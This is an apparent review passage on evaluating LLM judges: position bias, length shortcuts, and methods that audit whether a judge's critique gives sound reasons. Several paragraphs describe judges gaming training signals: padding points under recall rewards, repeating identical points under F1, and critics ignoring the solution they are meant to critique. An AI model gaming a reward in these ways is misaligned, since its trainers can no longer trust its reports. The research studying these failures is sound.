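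Norman and colleagues ran all their judges at temperature zero and used both tests. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability on MT-Bench, 0.992, where 1 means perfect agreement with itself. It also had the largest position bias of the 21 judges, and swapping the answers changed its verdict on 18.9% of the pairs. On JudgeBench its reliability was still 0.979, but swapping changed its verdict on 36.7% of pairs, very close to its error rate of 35.5%, as the know-or-guess model predicts. Qwen would look almost free of guessing if it were tested by repetition alone, even though many of its verdicts depended on the order of the answers, which has nothing to do with their quality.

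Stronger judges do much better on the same benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict on 2.0% of JudgeBench pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 on 2.2%, even though Norman and colleagues suppressed the judges' step-by-step reasoning where they could. On average, the 17 judges in this part of the study changed their verdicts on 17.3% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 9.9% on MT-Bench.

### When a flip means that the answers are close

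A judge that has to pick A or B may flip because the answers are about equally good. Yagubyan's pairs probably include many such cases. When the same judges scored each answer separately on a ten-point scale, the two scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly varied how close the answers were in quality. Their test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares every pair in both orders. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote all six. The judge may declare a tie, and a pair counts as inconsistent if the two verdicts disagree.

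All 13 general-purpose judges were less consistent on the hard version. The share of inconsistent pairs rose from 7.2% to 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge, from 14.3% to 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat, and from 22.1% to 57.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. A judge that guessed evenly among the three options would be inconsistent on 67% of pairs, so even Llama-3.1-8B did somewhat better than guessing. Qwen2.5-7B, which the team tested as a base for specialised judges, reached 81.5% on the hard version. Guessing evenly can't produce so high a rate, so this judge must have been favouring one position.

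Feng and colleagues suspect that judges change their criteria from pair to pair. To test this, they had a judge write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair of answers. Inconsistency fell by 16.1%, which supports the idea but leaves most of the inconsistency unexplained. They also gave 50 of the questions to 20 graduate students, who were inconsistent on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. Different students judged the two orders, so these figures include disagreement between people and aren't directly comparable with a single model's inconsistency.

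Brocai and Becker go further and argue that flips on close pairs are weak evidence about how well a judge ranks texts. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength θ, and text i beats text j with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). If the strengths differ by 0.1, the stronger text wins 52.5% of the time, so a flip is unsurprising. At a difference of 3, it wins 95% of the time, so a flip is strong evidence of an error.

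The study tested six small judges on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 student essays with human grades. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 66% of the closest quarter of readability pairs and on 96% of the most distant quarter. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, judges that were more consistent on distant pairs tended to reproduce the human ranking better (rank correlation 0.90). The correlation was only 0.25 for consistency on close pairs. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on 22% of readability pairs, yet it ranked the texts almost as well as GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78%.

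This is a good reason not to reject a judge for its overall flip rate, at least when the goal is to rank texts of widely varying quality. It is less reassuring for training, where a judge often compares several answers from the same model, as in the hard version of SAGE. It also doesn't excuse Qwen's flips on JudgeBench, where only one answer is correct, though Qwen may have been unable to tell the answers apart.

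### Errors that never flip

A judge that always picks the longer answer passes both tests, because neither swapping the order nor asking again changes which answer is longer. A judge that scores each answer separately also passes the swap test automatically. The 8B version of J1 that works this way gave the better answer the higher score on 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs and tied on 9.4%. It scored the worse answer higher on the remaining 37%, and swapping the order would not have revealed those errors.

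To find shortcuts, an evaluator has to change the suspected cue without changing which answer is better. Li and colleagues did this with 2,092 of their planted-error pairs. For the style test, a model rewrote both answers in more polished language. For the length test, it expanded only the flawed answer to about twice its length and kept the error. A judge passes on a pair only if it picks the better answer both before and after the edit.

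| Judge | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Right before and after polishing | Right before and after padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.0% | 19.9% | 82.8% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 14.4% | 90.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71.3% | 11.7% | 95.0% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0% | 5.7% | 96.0% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.3% | 1.6% | 93.7% | 92.9% |

GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 80.9% of pairs, but about a quarter of those verdicts were wrong. The swap test included pairs in which the flawed answer had been padded, so some of these errors probably came from a preference for length, which swapping the order doesn't remove. GPT-4o changed its verdict on a third of the pairs after the padding. Polishing both answers harmed the verdicts much less than padding the flawed one.

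These results seem to conflict with those of Norman and colleagues, who found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges on MT-Bench. They relied on natural differences in length, which come with many other differences between the answers. Padding one answer is a more direct test, but it may also make a planted error harder to notice, so some judges may have missed the error without favouring length as such.

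Misleading cues can push a judge below the coin-flip baseline. Li and colleagues also used JudgeBench-Pro, a set of 1,178 pairs altered to exploit judges' biases. GPT-4o was right in both orders on 51.1% of ordinary JudgeBench pairs but on only 11.0% of the altered pairs, where coin flips would give 25%. A strong position bias could also cause such a low score, but it would leave average accuracy over both orders near 50%. GPT-4o averaged about 23% on the knowledge questions, so the altered answers must have misled it in both orders on many pairs.

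None of these tests examines the reasons a judge gives. The judge in the presentation example could pass all of them and still give the same poor reason every time.

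## How is a judge's critique compared with what experts wrote?

A user asks for powerful ads for a product called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance to relieve stress" and a "count limit" of 100. Answer A has four ads about playing ahead of time, with hashtags, but never names Tips. Answer B has three ads that name Tips but don't mention playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, pick B, as did the human raters.

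Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compare the two judges' reasons with four reasons taken from the raters' comments:

1. A leaves out the product name, while B includes it.
2. A uses hashtags, which are inappropriate in ads.
3. A exceeds 100 characters if the hashtags count, while B stays under the limit.
4. B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

o3 gave the reasons numbered 1, 3 and 4. It said, for example, that at least two of A's ads are 110 to 120 characters long, which is true (the four ads have 119, 105, 90 and 120 characters). o3-mini gave none of the four. It praised B's emoji and clear labels, and it credited B for the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length of any ad.

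Wang, Liu and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually describes a model that has different goals from its trainers and behaves well in training so that they won't change those goals, which is how Hubinger and colleagues used it when they introduced it in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Nothing in o3-mini's critique suggests a hidden goal, so "unsound success" is a better description.

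Three teams have developed scores that measure the difference between critiques like these. For each score, a language model acts as the auditor and compares the judge's critique with a reference critique.

### RM-NLHF: matching the decisive arguments

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba call their method RM-NLHF, after the title of their paper. Their auditor works in five steps:

1. It checks whether the judge's critique makes the same point several times. If so, the critique scores 0.
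2. It counts the decisive arguments in the reference, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice on their own. If the reference identifies a fatal error, such as a critical factual mistake or a harmful statement, only that error counts.
3. It counts the decisive arguments in the judge's critique.
4. It looks for matches between the two. Matching arguments must have the same meaning and the same stance, so "Response A is more detailed" matches similar praise of A but not of B. Each of the judge's arguments can match only once.
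5. It calculates precision, recall and F1.

If the reference has R decisive arguments, the judge's critique has G, and M of them match, then

precision = M/G

recall = M/R

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall) = 2M/(G + R)

Precision is the share of the judge's arguments that also appear in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's arguments that the judge found. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. A critique passes if its F1 is above 0.5.

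Wang, Liu and colleagues print only some of o3's reasons for the slogan verdict. Suppose o3 gave five in all and the auditor counts every reason, both o3's and the experts', as decisive. Then precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 6/9, or 0.67, so o3's critique passes. o3-mini's critique has no matches and scores 0.

A strict auditor would leave out the reason about playing in advance, because it counts against B and can't justify choosing B. That removes one argument from each side and one match. F1 falls to 4/7, or 0.57, which still passes.

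The fatal-error rule prevents a judge from making up for a serious oversight with minor observations. In the French Revolution example, the judge missed the historical inaccuracy, so it would score 0 no matter how much it wrote about structure.

But the rule can fail a critique that finds the fatal error. With only one argument in the reference, such a critique has an F1 of 2/(G + 1), which is above 0.5 only if the judge gives at most two decisive arguments. A judge that names the fatal error and adds two other good arguments scores exactly 0.5 and fails. If the auditor treated the missing product name as a fatal error, o3's F1 would drop from 0.67 to 2/6, or 0.33, and the same critique would fail. The result can therefore depend on whether the auditor considers an error fatal or merely serious.

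More generally, a critique passes only if G is less than 4M − R. If the reference has three arguments, a critique that matches only one always fails. One that matches two can pass only if it contains at most four arguments, and one that matches all three can pass only if it contains at most eight.

Precision is there to discourage padding. When Wang and colleagues at Alibaba first trained judges with recall alone, the judges learned to write far too many points. The team added the check for repetition because judges trained for longer on F1 began to repeat identical points.

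The team also tried a version meant to count all arguments, including minor ones, but its prompt also defines an argument as a decisive reason that could justify the choice by itself. The main difference is that the prompt for decisive arguments opens with an instruction to ignore minor points.

### Rationale Consistency: the share of expert reasons recovered

Wang, Liu and colleagues first turn the human comments into a checklist. For their main test set, HelpSteer3-Atomic, they took 250 pairs from each of HelpSteer3's four subsets and had GPT-5 split the raters' comments into separate reasons. GPT-5 had to keep specific criticisms that the answers support, merge duplicates, and drop vague or conflicting remarks. It could add details from the answers to make a comment more concrete, but not new points. The team kept only pairs with three to seven reasons, because shorter and longer lists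 often came from poor feedback. The 1,000 pairs have 4.37 reasons on average, and the subset averages range from 4.08 for multilingual to 4.58 for programming.

One of these pairs concerns a user who insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. Answer A suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe, who may have called himself "mesmerized" by Thatcher, and explains that this would be a metaphor. Answer B says that it knows of no Geoffrey Hurd and that no sources support the story about Howe. The three raters preferred B, and GPT-5 reduced their comments to three reasons:

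- A's claim about "mesmerized" has no source.
- A doesn't directly refute the hypnosis story.
- A's discussion of metaphor is irrelevant.

GPT-5 discarded the comment that B is "less subjective" because the comment was itself subjective. It also discarded a rater's remark that the man's first name was really Douglas, on the grounds that this wasn't a criticism of either answer.

The judge then compares the two answers and lists its reasons from most to least important before giving its verdict. In the evaluation, every judge must give the same number of reasons, for example five, so that no judge can raise its score by listing more. This also caps the score on some pairs. If the experts gave seven reasons, a judge that gives five can recover at most 71% of them.

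The auditor compares the two lists and scores how well a judge's reason covers an expert's reason:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Covers the point fully, with its conditions and evidence |
| 0.75 | Covers the main point but lacks minor details |
| 0.5 | Addresses the point but misses several important parts |
| 0.25 | Mentions only part of the point |
| 0 | Misses or contradicts the point, or is too vague to locate the problem |

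Another of the team's examples shows how partial credit works. A user asks for a story in which characters from the manga *Naruto*, including Hinata, enter the world of Freedom Planet. Answer A also introduces a dragon named Hinata, and the experts complained that the shared name is confusing. Gemini 2.0 Flash, acting as judge, noted only that A has a Hinata dragon. The auditor gave this 0.25 because the judge didn't say why the dragon was a problem. The judge's other reasons, such as "a better plot", matched neither of the two remaining expert reasons, so the judge scored 0.25/3, or 8.3%, for the pair.

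Let s(i, j) be the auditor's score for expert reason i and judge's reason j. A one-to-one pairing uses each reason at most once. The calculation takes the pairing with the highest total, divides that total by the number of expert reasons, and averages the result over all N pairs of answers:

S = the largest sum of s(i, j) over all one-to-one pairings

Rationale Consistency = (S₁/n₁ + S₂/n₂ + … + S_N/n_N)/N

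S₁ is the best total for the first pair of answers and n₁ is the number of expert reasons for that pair. The other pairs are numbered the same way. For the slogan pair, o3 scores 3/4, or 75%, and o3-mini scores 0%.

One-to-one pairing stops a broad reason from getting credit more than once. Suppose a judge writes "A doesn't follow the user's instructions", which has some bearing on both the missing name and the character limit. If the auditor gave it 0.5 for each, it would score as much as a precise reason. With one-to-one pairing, it scores 0.5. The rule also limits credit for good reasons that share an item, so a judge that wrote "A omits the name, uses hashtags and is too long" as one item would get credit for only one of the three faults.

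Choosing the pairing with the highest total matters when one of the judge's reasons could match two of the experts'. Suppose the judge's first reason scores 1 for the missing name and 0.75 for the character limit, while its second scores 0.75 for the name and 0 for the limit. Pairing the first reason with the name, its best match, leaves the second with the limit, for a total of 1. Pairing the first with the limit and the second with the name gives a total of 1.5.

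Wang, Liu and colleagues print a prompt that tells the auditor to pick the single best match for each expert reason. The prompt has no explicit rule against using the same reason from the judge more than once, and it doesn't call for the full set of scores that this calculation needs. Whether the one-to-one rule holds in practice therefore depends on the auditor or on a later processing step.

The team also built a creative-writing set, CW-Atomic, with a different group of annotators. The requests come from online logs and cover popular science articles, film reviews, essays and fiction. Human writers and language models wrote the answers. Three annotators compared each of 350 pairs and had to support their comments with specific passages. The team removed the pairs on which the annotators disagreed, which left 207. They also had Gemini 3 Flash merge the comments and remove vague ones.

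These lists are less uniform than those in HelpSteer3-Atomic, which contain only faults. They also include strengths, and one item can combine several errors. In an article about a device that lets people see a new colour, for example, the losing answer mistook the device's name, Oz, for a professor's, cited the wrong journal and invented a research institute. All three errors form a single item. The annotators had been told to judge the writing and not its factual accuracy, but here they chose mainly on factual accuracy.

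### R-Align: naming the deciding factor

Lai and colleagues' auditor identifies the factors in the reference critique that decided the comparison, such as a factual error, a missed instruction or an insensitive tone. It ignores general politeness and stock remarks. It then checks whether the judge's critique explicitly names those factors, and outputs "Correct" or "Incorrect" rather than a count of reasons.

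A judge's critique can be worded differently from the reference, but it fails if it is vague (such as "A is more detailed than B"), invents a fault, or contradicts the reference. In one example from the prompt, the reference cites a mathematical error and the judge cites poor tone. The auditor must mark this "Incorrect" even if both prefer the same answer, because the judge may have made a lucky guess.

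Three rates summarise the results. Suppose a judge compares N pairs and gives C correct verdicts, and that the critiques for U of those correct verdicts fail the audit. Then

accuracy = C/N

spurious-correctness rate = U/C

fidelity score = (C − U)/N

The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the critique are right. Since (C − U)/N equals C/N × (1 − U/C),

fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − spurious-correctness rate)

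For example, Lai and colleagues report an accuracy of 74.7% and a spurious-correctness rate of 59.0% for RRM-32B, a generative reward model, on HelpSteer3. The formula gives 0.747 × 0.41, or 30.6%, the fidelity score they report. Out of 1,000 pairs, this judge would give about 747 correct verdicts, of which 441 would have failing critiques and 306 sound ones. The 59.0% is a share of the correct verdicts, so unsound successes make up 44% of all pairs.

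A judge's accuracy can rise while its fidelity score falls. If accuracy improves from 70% to 80% but the spurious-correctness rate rises from 40% to 50%, the fidelity score drops from 42% to 40%. Lai and colleagues shorten "fidelity score" to "F-Score", which is easy to confuse with the unrelated F1.

The slogan pair wasn't part of the audit. If the missing name and the character limit were the deciding factors, o3's critique would be rated "Correct" because it mentions both. The critique from o3-mini would be rated "Incorrect", so o3-mini's verdict would count as an unsound success.

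### The same critiques under three scores

All three methods clearly separate o3 from o3-mini. They disagree more about critiques that are too short or too long. The table adds two invented critiques of the slogan pair to the real ones. One mentions only the missing name, and the other gives all four expert reasons plus ten others.

| Critique | RM-NLHF | Rationale Consistency | R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
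| o3, three matches among five reasons | F1 0.67, pass | 75% | Correct |
| o3-mini, no matches | F1 0, fail | 0% | Incorrect |
| Only the missing name | F1 0.40, fail | 25% | Correct only if the name was the sole deciding factor |
| Four expert reasons and ten others | F1 0.44, fail | 100% if the four are among the first five | Correct unless some of the others are invented |

Rationale Consistency gives a judge a higher score for covering more of the experts' reasons. Each reason counts equally, whether it decided the comparison or was a side issue like the hashtags. RM-NLHF rewards a balance between covering the reference and leaving out everything else. R-Align rewards naming the decisive point, and most of the judge's other points don't affect the score.

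The methods also treat false statements differently. Suppose o3 had added a false sixth reason, that B misspells a word. Its Rationale Consistency would stay at 75% if the judge were allowed six reasons. Its F1 would fall from 0.67 to 0.60, but a true reason that the experts hadn't mentioned would have lowered it by the same amount. In both methods, the auditor sees only the two critiques, so it can't check whether B misspells anything. Lai and colleagues also give their auditor the request and both answers, so it can catch an invented fault.

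Any such comparison has trouble with true reasons that are missing from the reference. In the Thatcher example, GPT-5 was also a judge, and one of its four reasons was that A overlooks the likely intended person, Douglas Hurd. This is a good point, and one of the raters had mentioned the name Douglas, but the checklist no longer contained it. GPT-5 still scored 100% on Rationale Consistency because its other three reasons covered the whole checklist. Under F1, the remark about Hurd would have reduced its score from 1 to 0.86 if all four reasons counted as decisive and the same three matched.

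Lai and colleagues acknowledge the objection that several valid lines of reasoning can lead to the same verdict. They reply that strong models rarely fail their audit, which suggests that the reasons behind good preference data are fairly objective. This is some evidence against the objection, but strong models could also agree with the reference because they resemble the model that wrote it.

RM-NLHF also differs in requiring matching arguments to praise or criticise the same answer. Rationale Consistency has no such explicit rule, and in its published examples, praise for one answer only sometimes matches criticism of the other. In the Thatcher case, GPT-5 praised B for directly refuting the story and got full credit for the expert reason that A doesn't refute it. In another case, the experts criticised the second answer for lacking a "Unique Abilities" section. A judge that praised the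 first answer for including all the required sections, including "Unique Abilities", got no credit.

Finally, the scores cover different sets of verdicts. The spurious-correctness rate includes only correct verdicts, and RM-NLHF's pass mark can produce the same kind of rate. Rationale Consistency averages over all pairs, including those the judge got wrong. A judge could score 40% on it by recovering two of five expert reasons on every pair, and those two might include the decisive one each time, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that 60% of the judge's correct verdicts are unsound.

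### Who wrote the reference?

The references differ in how much of their content people wrote. RM-NLHF uses the human comments in HelpSteer3, which Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA collected. These comments are only a sentence or two long, which leaves little room for more than one or two arguments. Such short references make the F1 test harder for a judge that writes at length, because each argument beyond those in the reference lowers its precision.

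Rationale Consistency uses the same raters' reasons after GPT-5 has selected and rewritten them. This makes the reasons easier to match, but GPT-5's selection then determines which human remarks count. Even a careful summary can preserve a doubtful reading of the request, as the slogan checklist does. The raters took "count limit 100" to mean characters. If the user meant words, A easily complies, since its four ads total about 65 words. In that case, o3 got credit for repeating the raters' mistake.

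Lai and colleagues have Gemini 3 Pro write the references using two procedures. For HelpSteer3, the model receives the request, both answers and three human reviews, and combines the reviews into one critique. It must treat the reviewers' findings as fact and side with the majority. If reviewers disagree, objective errors outweigh matters of taste, and minor complaints about wording count for little. In the slogan case, such a reference would probably stress the missing name and the character limit and might not mention the hashtags.

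The other two datasets, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, have labels but no human-written reasons. For these, Gemini 3 Pro sees which answer won and has to find the decisive differences that support the label. If there are no important differences, it has to explain how minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting justify the label.

A judge that passes the audit on these two datasets has therefore agreed with Gemini 3 Pro's explanation of a label. No expert wrote that explanation, and whoever chose the label may have had different reasons. The procedure also produces a reference for every pair, even when the label is wrong or the answers are equally good. The prompt allows formatting as a last resort, so a judge that mentions bullet points can match the reference on one pair and count as superficial on the next.

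### Comparing the texts automatically

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human reasons in a form that needs less rewriting. Annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, including English, French, Urdu and Yoruba. For each pair, they gave separate preferences for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, with a written reason for each, for a total of 11,025 preferences. On 10.2% of the pairs, they preferred different answers on different criteria. Separate criteria let annotators record trade-offs like the one in the slogan pair, where B won despite leaving out part of the message.

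Mikhailov and colleagues compare the judge's text with the human text using automatic measures instead of having an auditor match individual reasons. One measure counts shared sequences of characters and words. Another converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how similar the two lists are. These measures take little effort to run and are repeatable, but they can miss a reversal, because "A exceeds the limit and B doesn't" and "B exceeds the limit and A doesn't" contain exactly the same words.

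Other measures use natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one text supports or contradicts another. They can detect the reversal and estimate how much of the human reasoning the judge's critique covers. Mikhailov and colleagues also use natural language inference to infer which answer a critique favours, then compare that implied verdict with the judge's stated verdict and with the human preference.

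They found that judges can write critiques that support their own verdicts even when those verdicts disagree with human preferences. Agreeing with the human preference doesn't show that a judge reasoned soundly either. o3-mini's critique praises B's labels and emoji, which supports its verdict for B. The raters also preferred B, but the critique contains none of their reasons.

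## Can a critique be checked without an expert's version?

An auditor that matches a judge's critique against an expert's can reject a valid reason because the expert left it out. It can also accept a reason that the expert gave but the judge supported with a false claim. In the slogan example, a judge could write that all four of A's ads exceed 100 characters, when one has only 90. An auditor that sees only the two critiques would count this as a match.

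On the first problem, Lai and colleagues point out that strong models rarely fail their audit. On HelpSteer3, the critique failed the audit for 5.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's correct verdicts, 11.7% of GPT-5's and 12.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had step-by-step thinking switched on.

Gemini 3 Pro's low failure rate is weak evidence because it both wrote the references and audited the critiques. On PPE-Preference, it matched the human label on only 62.7% of pairs, but its critique failed on 1.6% of those. The low rates for GPT-5 and Claude are better evidence, since other companies built those models. But they show only that most pairs have a reason that strong models tend to find. When a weaker judge fails on 40% of its correct verdicts, as Qwen3-14B did, some of those critiques may give a valid but less common reason. A critique can also agree with the reference and be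 wrong, because strong models can share a mistake.

An alternative is to check the critique against the answers themselves.

### DeCert: auditing the argument claim by claim

In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) treat a critique as an argument for its verdict, or a "decision certificate". Their method, DeCert, needs no reference critique. The judge has to write in a fixed format. For each criterion, it makes a checkable observation about each answer, then names the winner and explains why. It ends with a short overall decision and the letter of the answer it chose.

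The weight of each criterion depends on the task. For general requests, correctness and instruction following each have a weight of 0.30, completeness has 0.25 and clarity has 0.15. For programming and science, correctness rises to 0.40, instruction following falls to 0.25, completeness falls to 0.20 and clarity stays at 0.15. DeCert breaks the critique into claims, records which claims depend on which, and computes three scores between 0 and 1.

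Soundness measures whether the claims are true and follow from one another. For each claim, a verifier estimates g, how well the evidence supports its factual content, and l, how well it follows from its premises. The claim's own validity is g × l. Its final validity, q, is the lowest value of g × l among the claim and everything it depends on, so a conclusion can't be more reliable than its weakest premise. For each criterion, s is the lowest q among its claims, or 1 if the critique doesn't discuss that criterion. If w is the criterion's weight, then

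soundness = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × s₃^w₃ × …

Coverage measures whether the critique addresses the issues that matter. GPT-4o-mini reads the request and the two answers, but not the critique or the verdict, and lists up to six issues that should decide the comparison. It rates each issue's importance, r, from 1 to 3. A matching step then pairs each issue with at most one claim and scores the match, m, as 0, 0.5 or 1.

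coverage = (largest total of r × m × q over all one-to-one pairings)/(total of r over all issues)

The factor q reduces the credit for a claim that addresses the right issue but rests on a false premise. If the model finds no issues, Sun and colleagues leave the pair out.

Decision support measures whether the verified claims are enough to imply the verdict. Each criterion has a value from −1 (B is better) to 1 (A is better). A verified conclusion fixes or narrows this value. Without one, the value could lie anywhere in the range. Let L and U be the lowest and highest possible values for a criterion, and let v be 1 if the judge picks A and −1 if it picks B. The margin is the support for the verdict in the worst case:

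margin = v × (sum of w × (L + U)/2) − (sum of w × (U − L)/2)

decision support = (1 + margin)/2

If every verified conclusion is "A", "B" or "tie", the score simplifies to the total weight of the criteria that the chosen answer wins, plus half the weight of the ties. A score above 0.5 means that the verdict holds whatever the truth is about the criteria left open. Leaving out a criterion lowers the score as much as conceding it to the other answer. The judge's instructions allow it to omit a criterion on which the answers are equal, but it gets a higher score if it states the tie.

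The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

overall = (soundness × coverage × decision support)^(1/3)

The ordinary average of the scores 1, 1 and 0 is 0.67. Their geometric mean is 0, so a critique that fails completely on one score can't make up for it by doing well on the others.

### How one false premise lowers the score

In one pair that Sun and colleagues discuss, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A is correct, at about 6.62 hours. Answer B has a mistake in converting metres per second to metres per hour, and its result is about five minutes.

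Suppose a critique picks A on the premise that B used half the true speed of light. B's result is wrong, but B used the right speed, so the verifier gives the premise a support of 0.1. The critique's other claims are all true, and it finds A better on all four criteria. The two entries in the list of issues are B's wrong result (importance 3) and its use of minutes instead of hours (importance 1). The table compares this critique with one that correctly explains B's mistake.

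| Score | True premise | False premise |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1 | 0.1^0.40 = 0.40 |
| Coverage | (3 + 1)/4 = 1 | (3 × 0.1 + 1)/4 = 0.33 |
| Decision support | 1 | 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.60 |
| Overall | 1 | 0.43 |

Both critiques pick the right answer and are correct that B's result is wrong. The false premise still lowers the overall score by more than half. If the verifier had given that premise a support of 0, soundness and the overall score would both be 0.

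Sun and colleagues report the scores of two real critiques of this pair. Qwen3-8B wrote both, and both favour A, so an outcome reward would be 1 for each. One critique identifies the conversion error and scores 0.944 for soundness and 1 for both coverage and decision support, or 0.981 overall. The other calls B's "about 5 minutes" factually correct and prefers A partly because A uses the customary rounded speed of light. It scores 0.232 for soundness, 0.5 for coverage and 1 for decision support, or 0.488 overall.

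The second critique's perfect score for decision support is odd, because its conclusion about correctness rests on a false claim. That criterion should stay open, so the score shouldn't exceed 0.60. Sun and colleagues explain that the critique's stated conclusions all favour A. In practice, the score apparently counts stated conclusions even if their premises are false.

Their test with planted flaws supports the same conclusion. They edited 2,000 critiques and counted a flaw as detected if the score fell by more than 0.05.

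| Planted flaw | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Key issues removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

Under the formulas, invented evidence should often lower all three scores, as in the worked example. In the test, it usually lowered only soundness. The overall score still detected most of the critiques with invented evidence or reversed verdicts, but it missed about a third of those from which the team had removed key issues.

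Harmless edits sometimes lowered the score too. Adding a true advantage of the losing answer lowered it in 16.5% of cases, and adding true but irrelevant details lowered it in 20.5%. A judge can therefore lose points for fairly acknowledging the losing answer's strengths.

### The list of issues works like a reference

The judge that preferred the kinder answer because of its bullet points made a mostly true observation, so its critique could score high on soundness. DeCert could detect the problem only through coverage, and only if the list of issues included A's sympathy or B's coldness. If the list mentioned only formatting, the critique would get full credit. DeCert's criteria don't include kindness, so the model would also have to classify the issue under something like instruction following.

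The objection to matching therefore still applies, but less strongly. A valid reason that isn't on the list neither raises nor lowers coverage, whereas an extra decisive argument lowers F1 in RM-NLHF.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, try to make such lists reflect what human experts look for. They use about 12,000 human critiques to train a model that writes the key points for a pair of answers. A second model then labels each key point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. If m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect key points, the score is

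2m/(2m + u + 2e)

If there are four key points, a critique that covers two and omits two scores 0.67. A critique that covers two, omits one and gets one wrong scores 0.57.

The trained model can write key points for pairs that have no human critique. But the team trains it further on 48,000 such pairs, rewarding key points that rank critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones. A critique whose correct verdict was a lucky guess then counts as a good example, which can distort the auditor's standard for a good critique.

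### A yes-or-no check

Li and colleagues at Albany, who built the pairs with planted errors, use a simpler check. They use Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't one of the judges tested, to check whether the critique given with a correct verdict contains a real reason. They call the share that pass "rationale quality".

The prompt has two versions. The one for ordinary benchmarks specifies which answer is better but not why. The auditor accepts any specific, substantive fault in the losing answer or strength in the winning one. It rejects general praise and surface properties such as conciseness, formatting and a confident tone. This version allows for different valid reasons, but it might reject a complaint about formatting even when the user had asked for a table. Li and colleagues didn't validate this version against human judgments or report summary results for it.

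Their published results use the other version, in which the auditor also knows what type of error the wrong answer contains. A critique passes only if it identifies the planted error. This check needs no expert critique, but it needs pairs with a known error, and knowing the error makes the auditor's task much easier.

The auditor rejected 78 of 700 critiques. To validate the auditor, one person reviewed all 78, along with 42 that it had accepted. The person agreed with the auditor on 110 of these 120 critiques, or 91.7% (a kappa of 0.826). In all ten disagreements, the auditor had rejected a critique that the person accepted, and six involved an answer that left out an important qualification. The measured pass rates may therefore be slightly too low.

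However, the person could see the auditor's decisions, which probably increased agreement. Although no wrongly accepted critiques were found among 42, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

Of the 700 critiques, 100 from each of seven judges, 622 passed. The judges differed more on 245 hard pairs, chosen because at least one judge had got them wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on 44.4% of the critiques checked from these pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 83.3%. But the confidence intervals are 11% to 78% and 50% to 100%, which suggests that the figures represent only about four passes out of nine and five out of six. That difference could easily be due to chance.

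The pass rate also leaves out pairs that the judge got wrong. GPT-4o-mini's rate on the hard pairs was 75.0%, not far below Claude Sonnet 4.5's 85.7%. Multiplying each rate by the judge's accuracy, as in the fidelity score, gives 20.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 76.9% for Claude.

### Does the critique help an editor?

Another way to test a critique is to have someone use it to revise an answer and see whether the answer improves. This idea comes mostly from research on critiques of single answers. CriticBench, a 2024 benchmark, has a model critique a solution and say whether the solution is correct. The benchmark counts the critique as good if that verdict is right.

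In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people check this rule. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases. People rated the critique as high-quality in 68% of those cases and in 78% of the cases where the verdict was wrong, so in this sample a right verdict was no sign of a better critique.

Tang and colleagues instead have the model write a critique and then a corrected solution, and they score the corrected solution's final answer. About half of the original solutions are right, so a model that changed nothing would score about 50%. GPT-4o scored 55.1%, compared with 58.6% when it solved similar problems from scratch. A model could therefore take a shortcut by ignoring the solution it is supposed to critique and writing its own. Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage this.

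Giving the critique to a separate editor avoids part of the problem. In *EnGRICH*, Li and colleagues at Tsinghua gave critiques from several pairwise judges to two fixed editor models. The editors improved answers more with critiques from the judge trained on key points than with critiques from judges trained by other methods. In *CompassJudger-2* (2025), one judge's critiques helped every model tested improve its answers, while another judge's critiques often made the answers worse.

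Accurate verdicts don't guarantee useful critiques. *RefCritic* (2025) describes critics that became much better at detecting errors in competition mathematics after fine-tuning on examples. But their feedback barely helped models improve their solutions, and sometimes helped less than a model's critique of its own work.

The presentation example shows why editing can be a good test. An editor who follows the judge's critique would put B's remarks about the amygdala into a bulleted list, which wouldn't comfort the user. An editor who follows the reference critique would acknowledge the user's feelings. But a capable editor might add sympathy in both cases, so the poor critique would appear to have helped.

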